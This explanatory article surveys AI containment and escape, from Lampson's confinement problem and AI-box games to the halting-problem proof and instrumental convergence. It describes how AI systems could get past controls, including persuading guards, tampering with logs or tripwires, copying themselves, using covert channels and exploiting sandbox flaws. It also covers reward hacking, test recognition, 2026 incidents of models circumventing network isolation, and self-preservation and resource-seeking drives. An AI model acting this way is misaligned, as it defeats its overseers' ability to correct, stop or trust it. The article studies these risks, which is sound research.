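# AI escape from containment and resource limits: the predictions, the evidence, and whether the capability was sought

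## What do containment, resource limits and escape mean?

AI containment is the set of technical and human measures that keep an AI system within the computing environment and the access its operators have given it. An escape means that the system reaches computers or networks outside that environment. Engineers were working on ways to confine untrusted programs by the early 1970s. Containment became a practical question for AI developers when they began connecting language models to tools and letting them act. Researchers usually discuss escape as part of a larger worry, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice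 for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers have to assess and mitigate.

### Agents, sandboxes and limits

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model writes the next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain results along the way and may delegate work to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". Containment matters more for agents than for chatbots because there may be no person between the model's output and its effect on a real machine.

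A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that runs with only a few essential permissions and usually can't access the computer's files or network. An AI agent's sandbox is typically an isolated computer with its own files and software, and the agent can use or change anything inside it. Some sandboxes have no network connection, while others connect only to a few approved services that the agent needs to install software or fetch data.

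A resource limit is a cap on the time, memory, computing power, money or number of attempts a system may use. Most caps exist because computing time costs money, many jobs share the same machines, and a comparison between two models means little if one had ten times as long. A cap also limits the damage when something goes wrong, since an agent stuck in a loop stops when its time runs out.

Developers confine models during training because the models still make mistakes, often over many attempts that nobody watches individually. An agent learning to tidy a file system will delete the wrong files, and the developer wants those files to be worthless copies. Developers also confine models during testing, because a score means little if the model could look up the answers online. Testers also often want to see a model without its usual protections. *Investigating three real-world incidents in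 our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the company runs such evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring it puts around its released models, because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic adds that this is safe only if the containment is adequate. The sandbox therefore has to hold while other protections are off and before anyone knows how capable the model is.

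### The confinement problem

The technical idea goes back to Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a tax calculator that needs to see your income. Systems of the time could already stop the program from reading files it had no permission to read, but they could not easily stop it from sending the program's owner the data that the customer had given it. Lampson noted that a customer who gets wrong results can complain about them, but a leak generally leaves no sign that anything has happened.

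Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program, including one written to defeat it. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough. He called this "total isolation" but rejected it as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls, and a program can do very little without them.

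In the rest of the paper, Lampson looked for something weaker that would still work. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and someone else can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program must produce, such as the bill for its services, whose figures could carry a hidden message. Covert channels are effects that nobody designed for communication, such as a busy program slowing down the whole machine. His proposed rules allowed a confined program to call other programs if those were also confined or if the customer trusted them, and they let the customer determine in advance what went into the bill and the other channels. Enforcing these rules could take a lot of resources, so for customers willing to tolerate some leakage, he suggested only limiting how much could get through, which would take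 less. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Much of this also applies to AI agents. A useful program needs connections, each connection is a possible way out, and the people who build the sandbox have to decide how much leakage to accept. But Lampson's untrustworthy program worked for a human owner who was waiting outside for the data, while an AI agent in a test usually has no such accomplice, and its own model determines its next step. An agent that gets out can also fetch information or act on other people's machines, as well as leak data.

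*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) applied the problem to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a human across all domains. It treated containing such an AI as a special case of handling untrusted code, most closely related to the study of malicious software, and listed what that field had left undone. A container must first block unintended channels. It should also protect the logs from tampering, so that researchers can see what the system really computed. It should let them repeat a test with the same result, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous experiments from communicating. The paper notes that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

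Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work or the system, and heavy containment severely hinders both. Restricting an AI system to answering a few multiple-choice questions would be heavy containment, and would make the system hard to study and not very useful. They thought research in 2016 needed no more than light containment, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything stricter. Ten years later, Anthropic concluded from its own failures that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

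### Four events behind one phrase

"The AI escaped" can describe at least four different events, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. A team asks an agent to fix a faulty program that forecasts river levels. The agent has one hour and works in a sandbox without internet access.

Suppose a tester adds an instruction telling the agent to check whether it can reach the internet from its test environment. If the agent finds a way and reports it, this is a requested escape, because the agent did as it was told. In a well-planned test, the "internet" it reaches is a decoy.

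With the line removed, the agent works out that the repair would go faster with last year's rainfall figures, which are on a public website. The network block stops it from reaching the site, so it finds a weakness in the block, gets through and downloads the figures. Nobody asked it to do that, and it had to defeat a control to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a far more serious event of this kind, in which the company's models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet.

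In another run, the technician who set up the sandbox forgot to disconnect the network, so the agent's request for the rainfall figures succeeds. The agent has left its environment without being asked to, but it didn't have to break anything to do so. If its instructions said there was no internet, it may treat the website as part of the exercise. The incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 began with a similar open path. How an agent gets out is separate from what it does outside, and one that leaves through an open path can still do harm.

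Finally, suppose the network block keeps the agent inside. The repair is unfinished when the hour ends, and the agent obtains another forty minutes of computing time that nobody granted. It has overrun a resource limit. "Escape" is a poor word for this, and the only consequence may be a slightly larger bill. The case belongs in the comparison because the time limit, like the network block, was a control the team relied on.

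An overrun can also happen because a tester asked for it, because the agent defeated the cap, or because somebody forgot to switch the cap on. Some cases are hard to classify. In cybersecurity tests, the tester tells the agent to break into a practice target. If the agent also breaks out of the practice network, it makes most sense to count the escape as unrequested, because the tester didn't ask for that attack. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (the fit between their behaviour and human intentions), but admitted that the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

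### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do when it tries, while a propensity is something it tends to do unprompted. Having a propensity does not imply having wishes or feelings. One could measure a propensity by running the river task a thousand times and counting the runs in which the agent tries to get past the network block.

The requested escape in the example is good evidence of capability but almost no evidence of propensity. A thousand runs without an escape attempt suggest a low propensity under those conditions, but they don't show what the agent could do if asked. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) stresses that the capabilities relevant to loss of control are not sufficient for it to occur, since a system must also have a propensity to use them against human intentions. It adds that loss of control also depends on the setting. An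 agent connected to a power grid or to rented cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, whatever their propensities.

Capability and propensity are both hard to measure. A model may fail a capability test only because the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do through better prompts, more tools, more attempts or extra training, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst that is possible, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the Singapore agenda. Propensity is hard to measure because some models now recognise tests and behave differently in them. The agenda cites an evaluation of a Claude model by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found so much of this recognition that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable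 evidence of the model's actual alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also criticises many evaluations for reporting scores without connecting them to loss of control, which leaves the evidence scattered and unevenly weighed.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Some propensities come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or a human judge scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses how attempts are scored, but the procedure strengthens any high-scoring behaviour the model finds, whether or not the developer had it in mind.

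Reward hacking is earning the reward or score in a way the designers did not intend. If the river agent's score is the number of checks its repaired program passes, the agent could write a program that recognises those checks and returns the expected answers, without forecasting real rivers any better. Reward hacking is not itself a kind of escape, since the agent in this example stays inside its sandbox and within its limits, but it becomes relevant when crossing a boundary would also raise the score. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that training mistakenly rewards.

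### Five senses of "deliberate"

When people discover that an agent can leave its sandbox, they ask whether its developer gave it that ability on purpose. The answer depends on what the developer did, and there are five distinct possibilities.

- A capability is a by-product of general improvement when it appears because the model got better at many things at once, as when a model trained on text in forty languages can translate between two that nobody had paired.
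- Training reinforces a capability by accident when the reward happens to favour it, as when a writing assistant grows skilled at padding because the people who scored its answers preferred long ones.
- A developer trains a capability for a related purpose, such as defence, when the skill is wanted but one of its uses is not. A model that learns to find loopholes in contracts so that a firm can close them can find the same loopholes for the other side.
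- Testers draw a capability out when their methods reveal what ordinary use does not, as when a model that fails at long multiplication succeeds once someone tells it to write down each step.
- Researchers install a capability or trait for study when they train it into a model in order to examine it, for example by teaching a model to misstate the capital of France and then checking whether an inspection method can find the fault. Such a model is known as a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies of biology.

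One capability can fit several of these descriptions. A model might become good at finding software flaws through general improvement, get better through training meant to help defenders, and show its full skill only when testers try to draw it out. The distinction between drawing out an ability and installing one is also unclear, because elicitation sometimes includes extra training, and enough extra training can create a new ability.

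The by-product case is the hardest to judge. A developer who has watched earlier models gain a skill as they grew more capable can expect the next model to have more of it. If the developer builds that model anyway, the skill is foreseeable even though nobody aimed at it. Whether the developer produced the skill deliberately depends on whether "deliberately" requires aiming at a result or only foreseeing it.

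## Who predicted that a confined AI would get out, and on what grounds?

The prediction began as a worry about who would be in charge once machines could out-think people. In 1951 Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Elsewhere that year he was gloomier. He expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In neither passage does he explain how machines would avoid being switched off.

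The statistician I. J. Good was more optimistic in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he imagined machine "oracles" that would solve the hardest problems of science and offer political and economic advice. He guessed they would arrive in 1978. He wanted the United Nations to eventually control a single oracle, because he feared that several might come into conflict. He did not mention any need to confine it.

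Three years later, Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, but Good now added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often omit this condition.

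The condition is strange because the people in charge need the machine's help to stay in charge, but it follows from the rest of Good's argument. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at, so human engineers could not rely on understanding the design. He did not predict an escape or describe how one could happen, and he left open what would follow if the condition were not met.

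### A prisoner who thinks faster than the guard

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing part. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming but argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and safely use their results. Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

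Vinge's argument about physical confinement is a thought experiment. You are locked in your house and can exchange only a little data with your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. If they spend an hour discussing one of your suggestions, you have more than a century to prepare the next. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He called this "weak superhumanity", since the prisoner is only a fast human. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's, and to be even harder to confine.

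Speed gives Vinge's prisoner more time to think, but no new facts. Someone who has never seen the lock can't work out its combination however long they think, and the masters can take as long as they like to check each piece of advice, or ignore it. The argument works because the masters want the advice. They built the machine to get answers they couldn't find themselves, and those are also the answers they are least able to check. Vinge therefore expects the masters to let the machine out themselves, by following a plan whose consequences they don't understand.

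He had a separate argument against building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the dangerous version. Because this argument is more about people than about the machine, it would apply even to a perfect container if the container slowed its owner down.

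The philosopher David Chalmers described a similar trade-off in 2010. He considered raising AI systems inside a simulated world, where they could act freely without affecting ours, and releasing them only after observation had shown that they were benign. In the ideal version, a "leakproof" singularity, nothing would leave the simulation. He concluded that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because merely observing a system lets information out, and a system that has no effect on us is of no use to us. The observers could also let the system out. If it could talk to them, it might describe the diseases it would cure once free, and a sufficiently intelligent system could work out from human psychology how to persuade them. It wouldn't need a conversation if it had read enough human writing to model its observers and behave accordingly.

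Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information getting in as well as out. He said the designers shouldn't talk to the systems, give them human texts or leave signs that their world was designed. A superintelligence might still find such signs, and he thought one that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, when the systems would be only somewhat more capable than people, because even a leaky simulation is safer than starting with a robot. People now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then talk to them, which breaks his conditions from the start.

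### Why not just unplug it?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci gave the obvious reply in a commentary on Chalmers carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought that if the simulated beings became a threat, the easiest answer would be to "simply unplug the machines". This objection is stronger than many replies to it acknowledge. A program needs hardware and the hardware needs electricity, however intelligent the program is. People who discover a misbehaving program on a computer in their own building can stop it.

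That case assumes the operators notice in time, want to shut the system down and have access to all of it. Babcock and colleagues agree that present software is easy to interrupt, and they describe containment as the work of keeping it that way. A system that understood its situation might get around the off switch, for instance by tampering with the records that would alert its operators or by copying itself to other computers. Unplugging the original achieves little once a copy is running elsewhere, so the off switch depends on containment. Chalmers also thought that turning off all the simulated beings would be a form of genocide if they were conscious. He preferred to slow the simulation down while people decided what to do.

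In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested "tripwires", monitors that automatically shut a system down if it starts to behave dangerously. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy object in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that a system in full control of its own hardware might remove them, particularly if, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, most goals give a system a reason to protect itself. They therefore propose using containment to protect the shutdown mechanism too, with walls inside the container as well as around it, so that the system can neither reach its tripwires nor learn what they detect.

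### An AI that only answers questions

If conversation with an AI is dangerous, one response is to limit it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. Good had used the name fifty years earlier. They concluded that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated the same subject as a security problem in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012).

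LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists the safeguards that these two papers discuss. Some restrict the machine physically, by isolating it and denying it control of any machinery. Others restrict its knowledge or memory, by limiting its input and output, periodically erasing its memory, or encrypting parts of its own program. The list also includes a virtual world in which bad intentions would show first, and various ways of shaping the machine's motivations.

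Yampolskiy's main contribution was to treat conversation with the AI as a channel that engineers can measure and narrow. According to Babcock and colleagues, he ranked levels of communication by how much information they share, proposed a protocol meant to prevent hidden messages, and set out which questions would be safe to ask. He expected attacks on the guards as well as on the equipment. Babcock and colleagues, who include Yampolskiy, believe his limits could keep even a superintelligence from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous.

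Limiting an oracle to multiple-choice answers might guard against the persuasive speech that Chalmers feared. An oracle that answers ten questions, each with four options, has about a million possible messages. That is roughly what fits in three typed characters, which is too little to talk most people into anything. The limit is less reliable against the "helpful advice" that Vinge feared. If one of the questions is which of four compounds a factory should make, the oracle needs only two bits to choose the harmful one, and the people asking presumably don't know the answer.

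*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the scheme in Bostrom's book, which distinguishes limiting what a superintelligence can do from shaping what it wants. Boxing, which means physical or informational containment, is one way to limit it. The others are tripwires, slower hardware or poorer data, and making the machine depend on a reward that humans hand out. Bostrom found weaknesses in all of them. For example, the machine might not trust people to deliver the reward, and isolating it completely would forgo the enormous benefits that were the reason for building it. If any channel is left open for those benefits, however small, containment is not guaranteed. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports general agreement that such measures are at best temporary.

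### The AI-box games

Much of this debate is about whether an AI could persuade a determined person to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, kept meeting people who said they could always say no, and in 2002 he offered to test this. He would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If they hadn't let him out by the end, he would pay them. He played Nathan Russell that March for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20.

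Those games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules all along. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as a share of the stake. The gatekeeper must let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does it count if the gatekeeper only grants the AI something that a real one could use to escape, such as a limited internet connection. In these respects the game is harder for the AI player than the real situation would be for an AI.

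Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, has sole authority to open the box and can't consult anyone. If the AI player announces a cure for cancer, the cure works, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. A laboratory could spend a month testing the cure and require three signatures. But the gatekeeper is free to ignore every argument and even to drop out of character, which makes a release surprising regardless of the other rules.

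Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* reports three later games, for stakes of up to $5,000. He won one and lost two before he stopped playing, which left him with three wins in five. Justin Corwin ran 26 trials. LessWrong Wiki gives no tally of his wins, only the statement that both men got out "on many - but not all - occasions". Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him, and his stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Corwin approached his subjects himself and set no time limit. Tuxedage later reported victories and proposed rule changes in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game from the gatekeeper's side.

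These games are nearly worthless as a measure of how often people give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents were a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, and people who volunteer may be unusually stubborn or unusually interested in losing. Nor do the two losses establish that people resist better when real money is involved, because three games are too few.

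The games are better evidence against the narrower claim they were designed to test, that nothing could persuade a particular person to let the AI out. If someone sincerely makes that claim, one genuine release is enough to show they were wrong about themselves. It doesn't matter that the players selected themselves, because the people who make the claim are the ones to test. But the release has to be genuine, and the rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome without the other's consent. According to LessWrong, the text of Yudkowsky's games has never become public, so an outsider can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument inside the story or had some reason outside it, such as wanting other people to take the danger seriously.

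Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by saying that readers of a transcript would just say they wouldn't have fallen for it. He may be right about that, but secrecy also hides the evidence from anyone who would have judged it fairly. Hal Finney, a reader of his, suggested letting third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's refusal was. This would have helped without revealing the method.

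It is also unclear which way the role-play biases the result. In *AI box role plays*, a discussion on LessWrong, one side argues that someone guarding the real world would be harder to persuade than someone trying to win a game. The other side replies that a player can ignore the stakes in the story, whereas a real guard might open the box because a million lives seemed to depend on it. Both effects are plausible. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a fair description.

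Babcock and colleagues nevertheless rely on the games to argue that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system once it passes some level of intelligence, and that at a higher level even its log files need careful handling. These precautions may well be sensible, but they need better support than a few secret, role-played chats.

### Getting out through the software

The predictions above depend on a guard letting the AI out, and usually on the AI being far more intelligent than humans. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues predicted an escape that requires neither. They imagined an AI about as capable as a very clever person, trained to get the highest possible score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores everything in the game that affects the score, including bugs, because it has no reason to distinguish them from the rules. Human players have already used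 such bugs to take control of the game's program and set the score to the largest number it can hold, a little over two billion.

In their story, the AI has now learned that breaking out of one program greatly raises its score. That gives it a reason to try breaking into the computer that is simulating the games console, where the score may be able to go even higher. If that works too, it is running on an ordinary server, where it might discover the internet, humanity and all the other games of Mario with low scores. They allow that what follows could be harmless, but the system has already left two restricted environments without being hostile or talking to anyone.

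This prediction relies on ordinary facts about software. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their later paper and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had suffered a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. New ones were turning up fast enough to suggest that many remained. They thought developers could probably fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand something smarter than a human. They also quoted a computer security maxim that anyone can invent a system he himself cannot break. A developer's confidence in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that it is secure, and they wanted independent experts to attack and review the design for years before anyone depended on it.

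Disconnecting an AI's computer from the network gives only limited protection. Babcock and colleagues note that developers sometimes create connections by accident while working around a technical problem. Computers also emit radio signals as they run, and a program could in principle alter these by changing what it computes, which would give it one of Lampson's covert channels. Babcock and colleagues consider such attacks possible but are more concerned about undiscovered software flaws. Even complete disconnection would do little to meet their other requirements, such as tamper-proof logs.

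They proposed using several different barriers at once, so that one flaw wouldn't defeat them all, and adding alarms to catch an intruder between layers. They also suggested putting a human security researcher in the AI's position and seeing how far the researcher could get. They agreed with Vinge's conclusion for the long run. They saw containment as a tool for testing systems while people work on making them trustworthy, and held that a system no longer needs a container once it can be trusted. Of the early accounts, theirs is the closest to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, which involved network controls that failed or were missing.

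### The proof that containment is incomputable

These arguments all depend on what a clever system would probably manage to do. Alfonseca and colleagues made the stronger claim that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because of limits on computing itself. Their paper first circulated in 2016 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

The proof uses a result from the 1930s about the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no such method exists. If you had one, you could write a contrary program that reads the text of another program and uses your method to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program then loops forever if the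 prediction is that the other program stops, and stops if the prediction is that it runs forever. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what your method predicts it will do, so the method can't be correct for all programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R, whose input D is the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm humans. They argue that no such procedure exists.

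1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I can't hurt anyone, because T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world.
2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and is harmless if T runs forever.
4. Ask the supposed procedure whether HaltHarm will do harm. A correct answer would also tell you whether T stops.
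5. You could do this for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem. Since nobody can solve it, the procedure Harm doesn't exist.

To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine can simulate any other program, that its input can include anything such a program could receive, and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms humans. Deciding whether the machine is safe then includes deciding every case of HaltHarm. Rice's theorem, a more general result, extends the difficulty to almost any question about what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by the same reasoning, people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

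### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is sound, but it concerns predicting what a program will do, while a sandbox mostly works by withholding the means to do it, which requires no prediction. The proof even relies on this, since its first step assumes that T can run in perfect isolation without hurting anyone. If HarmHumans were removed from the language, HaltHarm would be harmless for every T. That would amount to Lampson's total isolation, which is impractical because any useful system needs some actions that could do harm. The theorem applies to deciding when to permit those actions.

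The theorem also rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program, and doesn't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Yampolskiy, who is deeply pessimistic about control, gives the example of a noughts and crosses program that never changes, which people can establish is safe by checking its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the mathematical verification of train scheduling software, but reply that such methods work only for highly restricted programs, and that nobody can restrict a superintelligence in this way and still have it help with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering, which the theorem doesn't support.

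The paper's own example shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A "busy beaver" is the very simple program that writes the most symbols among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. No general method can identify the busy beaver for every size. The best candidate with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols and took 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared in 2016, mathematicians suspected that about forty other programs of that size ran forever, but they hadn't been able to prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the candidate was the busy beaver.

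An AI agent with a command line is harder to check than a program that plays noughts and crosses, because the agent will run programs that it or somebody else has written, and checking it can be as hard as checking all of them. If the computer stops HaltHarm after one hour, HaltHarm does harm only if T finishes within that hour, and a checker can find that out by running T in isolation for an hour. The undecidability comes entirely from allowing unlimited time. Real tests do have limits, but checking them this way may still take far too much computation, especially when the input is the state of the world and the checker would have to simulate that as well.

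The definition of containment also requires the control strategy to permit every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. Without the first requirement, a correct test is easy to describe: it runs a program only if someone produces a valid proof, by a deadline, that the program is safe. This test never lets a harmful program through, provided the proof covers everything that matters, but it refuses some harmless ones, such as a HaltHarm whose T runs forever when nobody can prove that it does. The automatic checks in many programming languages make the same tradeoff, rejecting some programs that would have run perfectly well. Undecidability rules out a test that makes no mistakes in either direction, but it doesn't tell us how useful the wrongly refused programs would be.

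Alfonseca and colleagues note at the end of their paper that nobody can prove that an arbitrary phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people routinely install apps and are confident, for practical purposes, that they are safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that keeps learning, but admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

### What counts as confinement that works

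Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that." Vinge and Chalmers made claims of the second kind. The incomputability theorem is of the first kind, but it proves only that no procedure can perfectly judge arbitrary programs. Nobody in this debate has proved that a given system must escape a given container within a limited time.

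Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who claim that advanced AI can be controlled. He knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that it can be, and he points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it. He analysed the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and held that there is no such thing as partial safety where human extinction is possible. A container that holds for only five years fails that standard. But a laboratory testing next month's model needs its container to hold only for the length of the test, and can then build a better container.

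The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the worst case as a starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can control it with methods other industries already use, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They argue that a system gains power when people connect it to things, which people can decline to do, and not through intelligence alone. Vinge's prisoner looks less alarming on this view, because its masters don't have to build anything it suggests and can check its suggestions with other tools and other people.

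Someone who expects superintelligence soon will reject the premise, and the disagreement is then about forecasts. Another reply, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that the ordinary methods work only if people apply them. Vinge expected competition to reward those who loosened the restrictions, and Babcock and colleagues doubted that developers in 2016 would adopt anything beyond the lightest containment. A company racing to connect its agents to email, payment systems and its own servers can stop at any time, but its customers are paying for those connections.

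## Why would an AI with an ordinary goal go past its limits?

Vinge's prisoner wants to leave the house, and Chalmers feared a simulated mind that wanted to get out of its simulation, but a machine could have a reason to escape without hating people or longing for freedom. The game-playing AI that Babcock and colleagues imagined would leave because leaving raises its score, though their story depends on the bugs in one video game. Steve Omohundro had already argued more generally that almost any goal is easier to reach with more time, computing power and money, so a machine that is good at reaching goals will tend to seek these things.

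### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He predicted that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would do things nobody had programmed it to do: resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. It can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Other people own the computers and the money, but the robot's goal gives no weight to their property or their lives, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Copies on other machines would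 protect it if one machine were lost, and *the basic ai drives in one sentence* (2016) adds that a system should copy itself if this lets it play more chess.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected systems to act on them unless something explicitly counteracted them. He wanted designers to counteract them by building machines with cooperative goals, and societies to back this up with laws and enforcement, as they do for people.

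*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk in Memphis, considers using operating system barriers to stop a machine from rewriting its own code. Omohundro expected the machine to treat the barriers as "problems to solve" if rewriting the code would serve its goals. The same reasoning applies to a sandbox or a time limit whenever crossing it would help with the task.

### Useful for almost any goal

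Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve the final ones. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would help across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The instrumental goals he proposes are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

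He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without any urge to, because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Similarly, an agent might take extra computing time because it helps with some other goal.

An agent with a modest goal may still have a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less valuable than the last, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action is more valuable. This argument assumes that the agent doesn't have to give up anything that matters to it to get the resources. Bostrom accepted that acquiring them may not be worthwhile for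 agents that have no easy way to do it or that face equally powerful competitors. The same may be true of an agent in a well-guarded sandbox, since getting out takes effort and somebody may notice. So convergence gives the agent a reason to cross the boundary, but other reasons may outweigh it.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument in words, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function R gives each state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects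 the largest total discounted reward possible under R, written V*(s, γ) when the agent starts from state s.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they measure by averaging the best total over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

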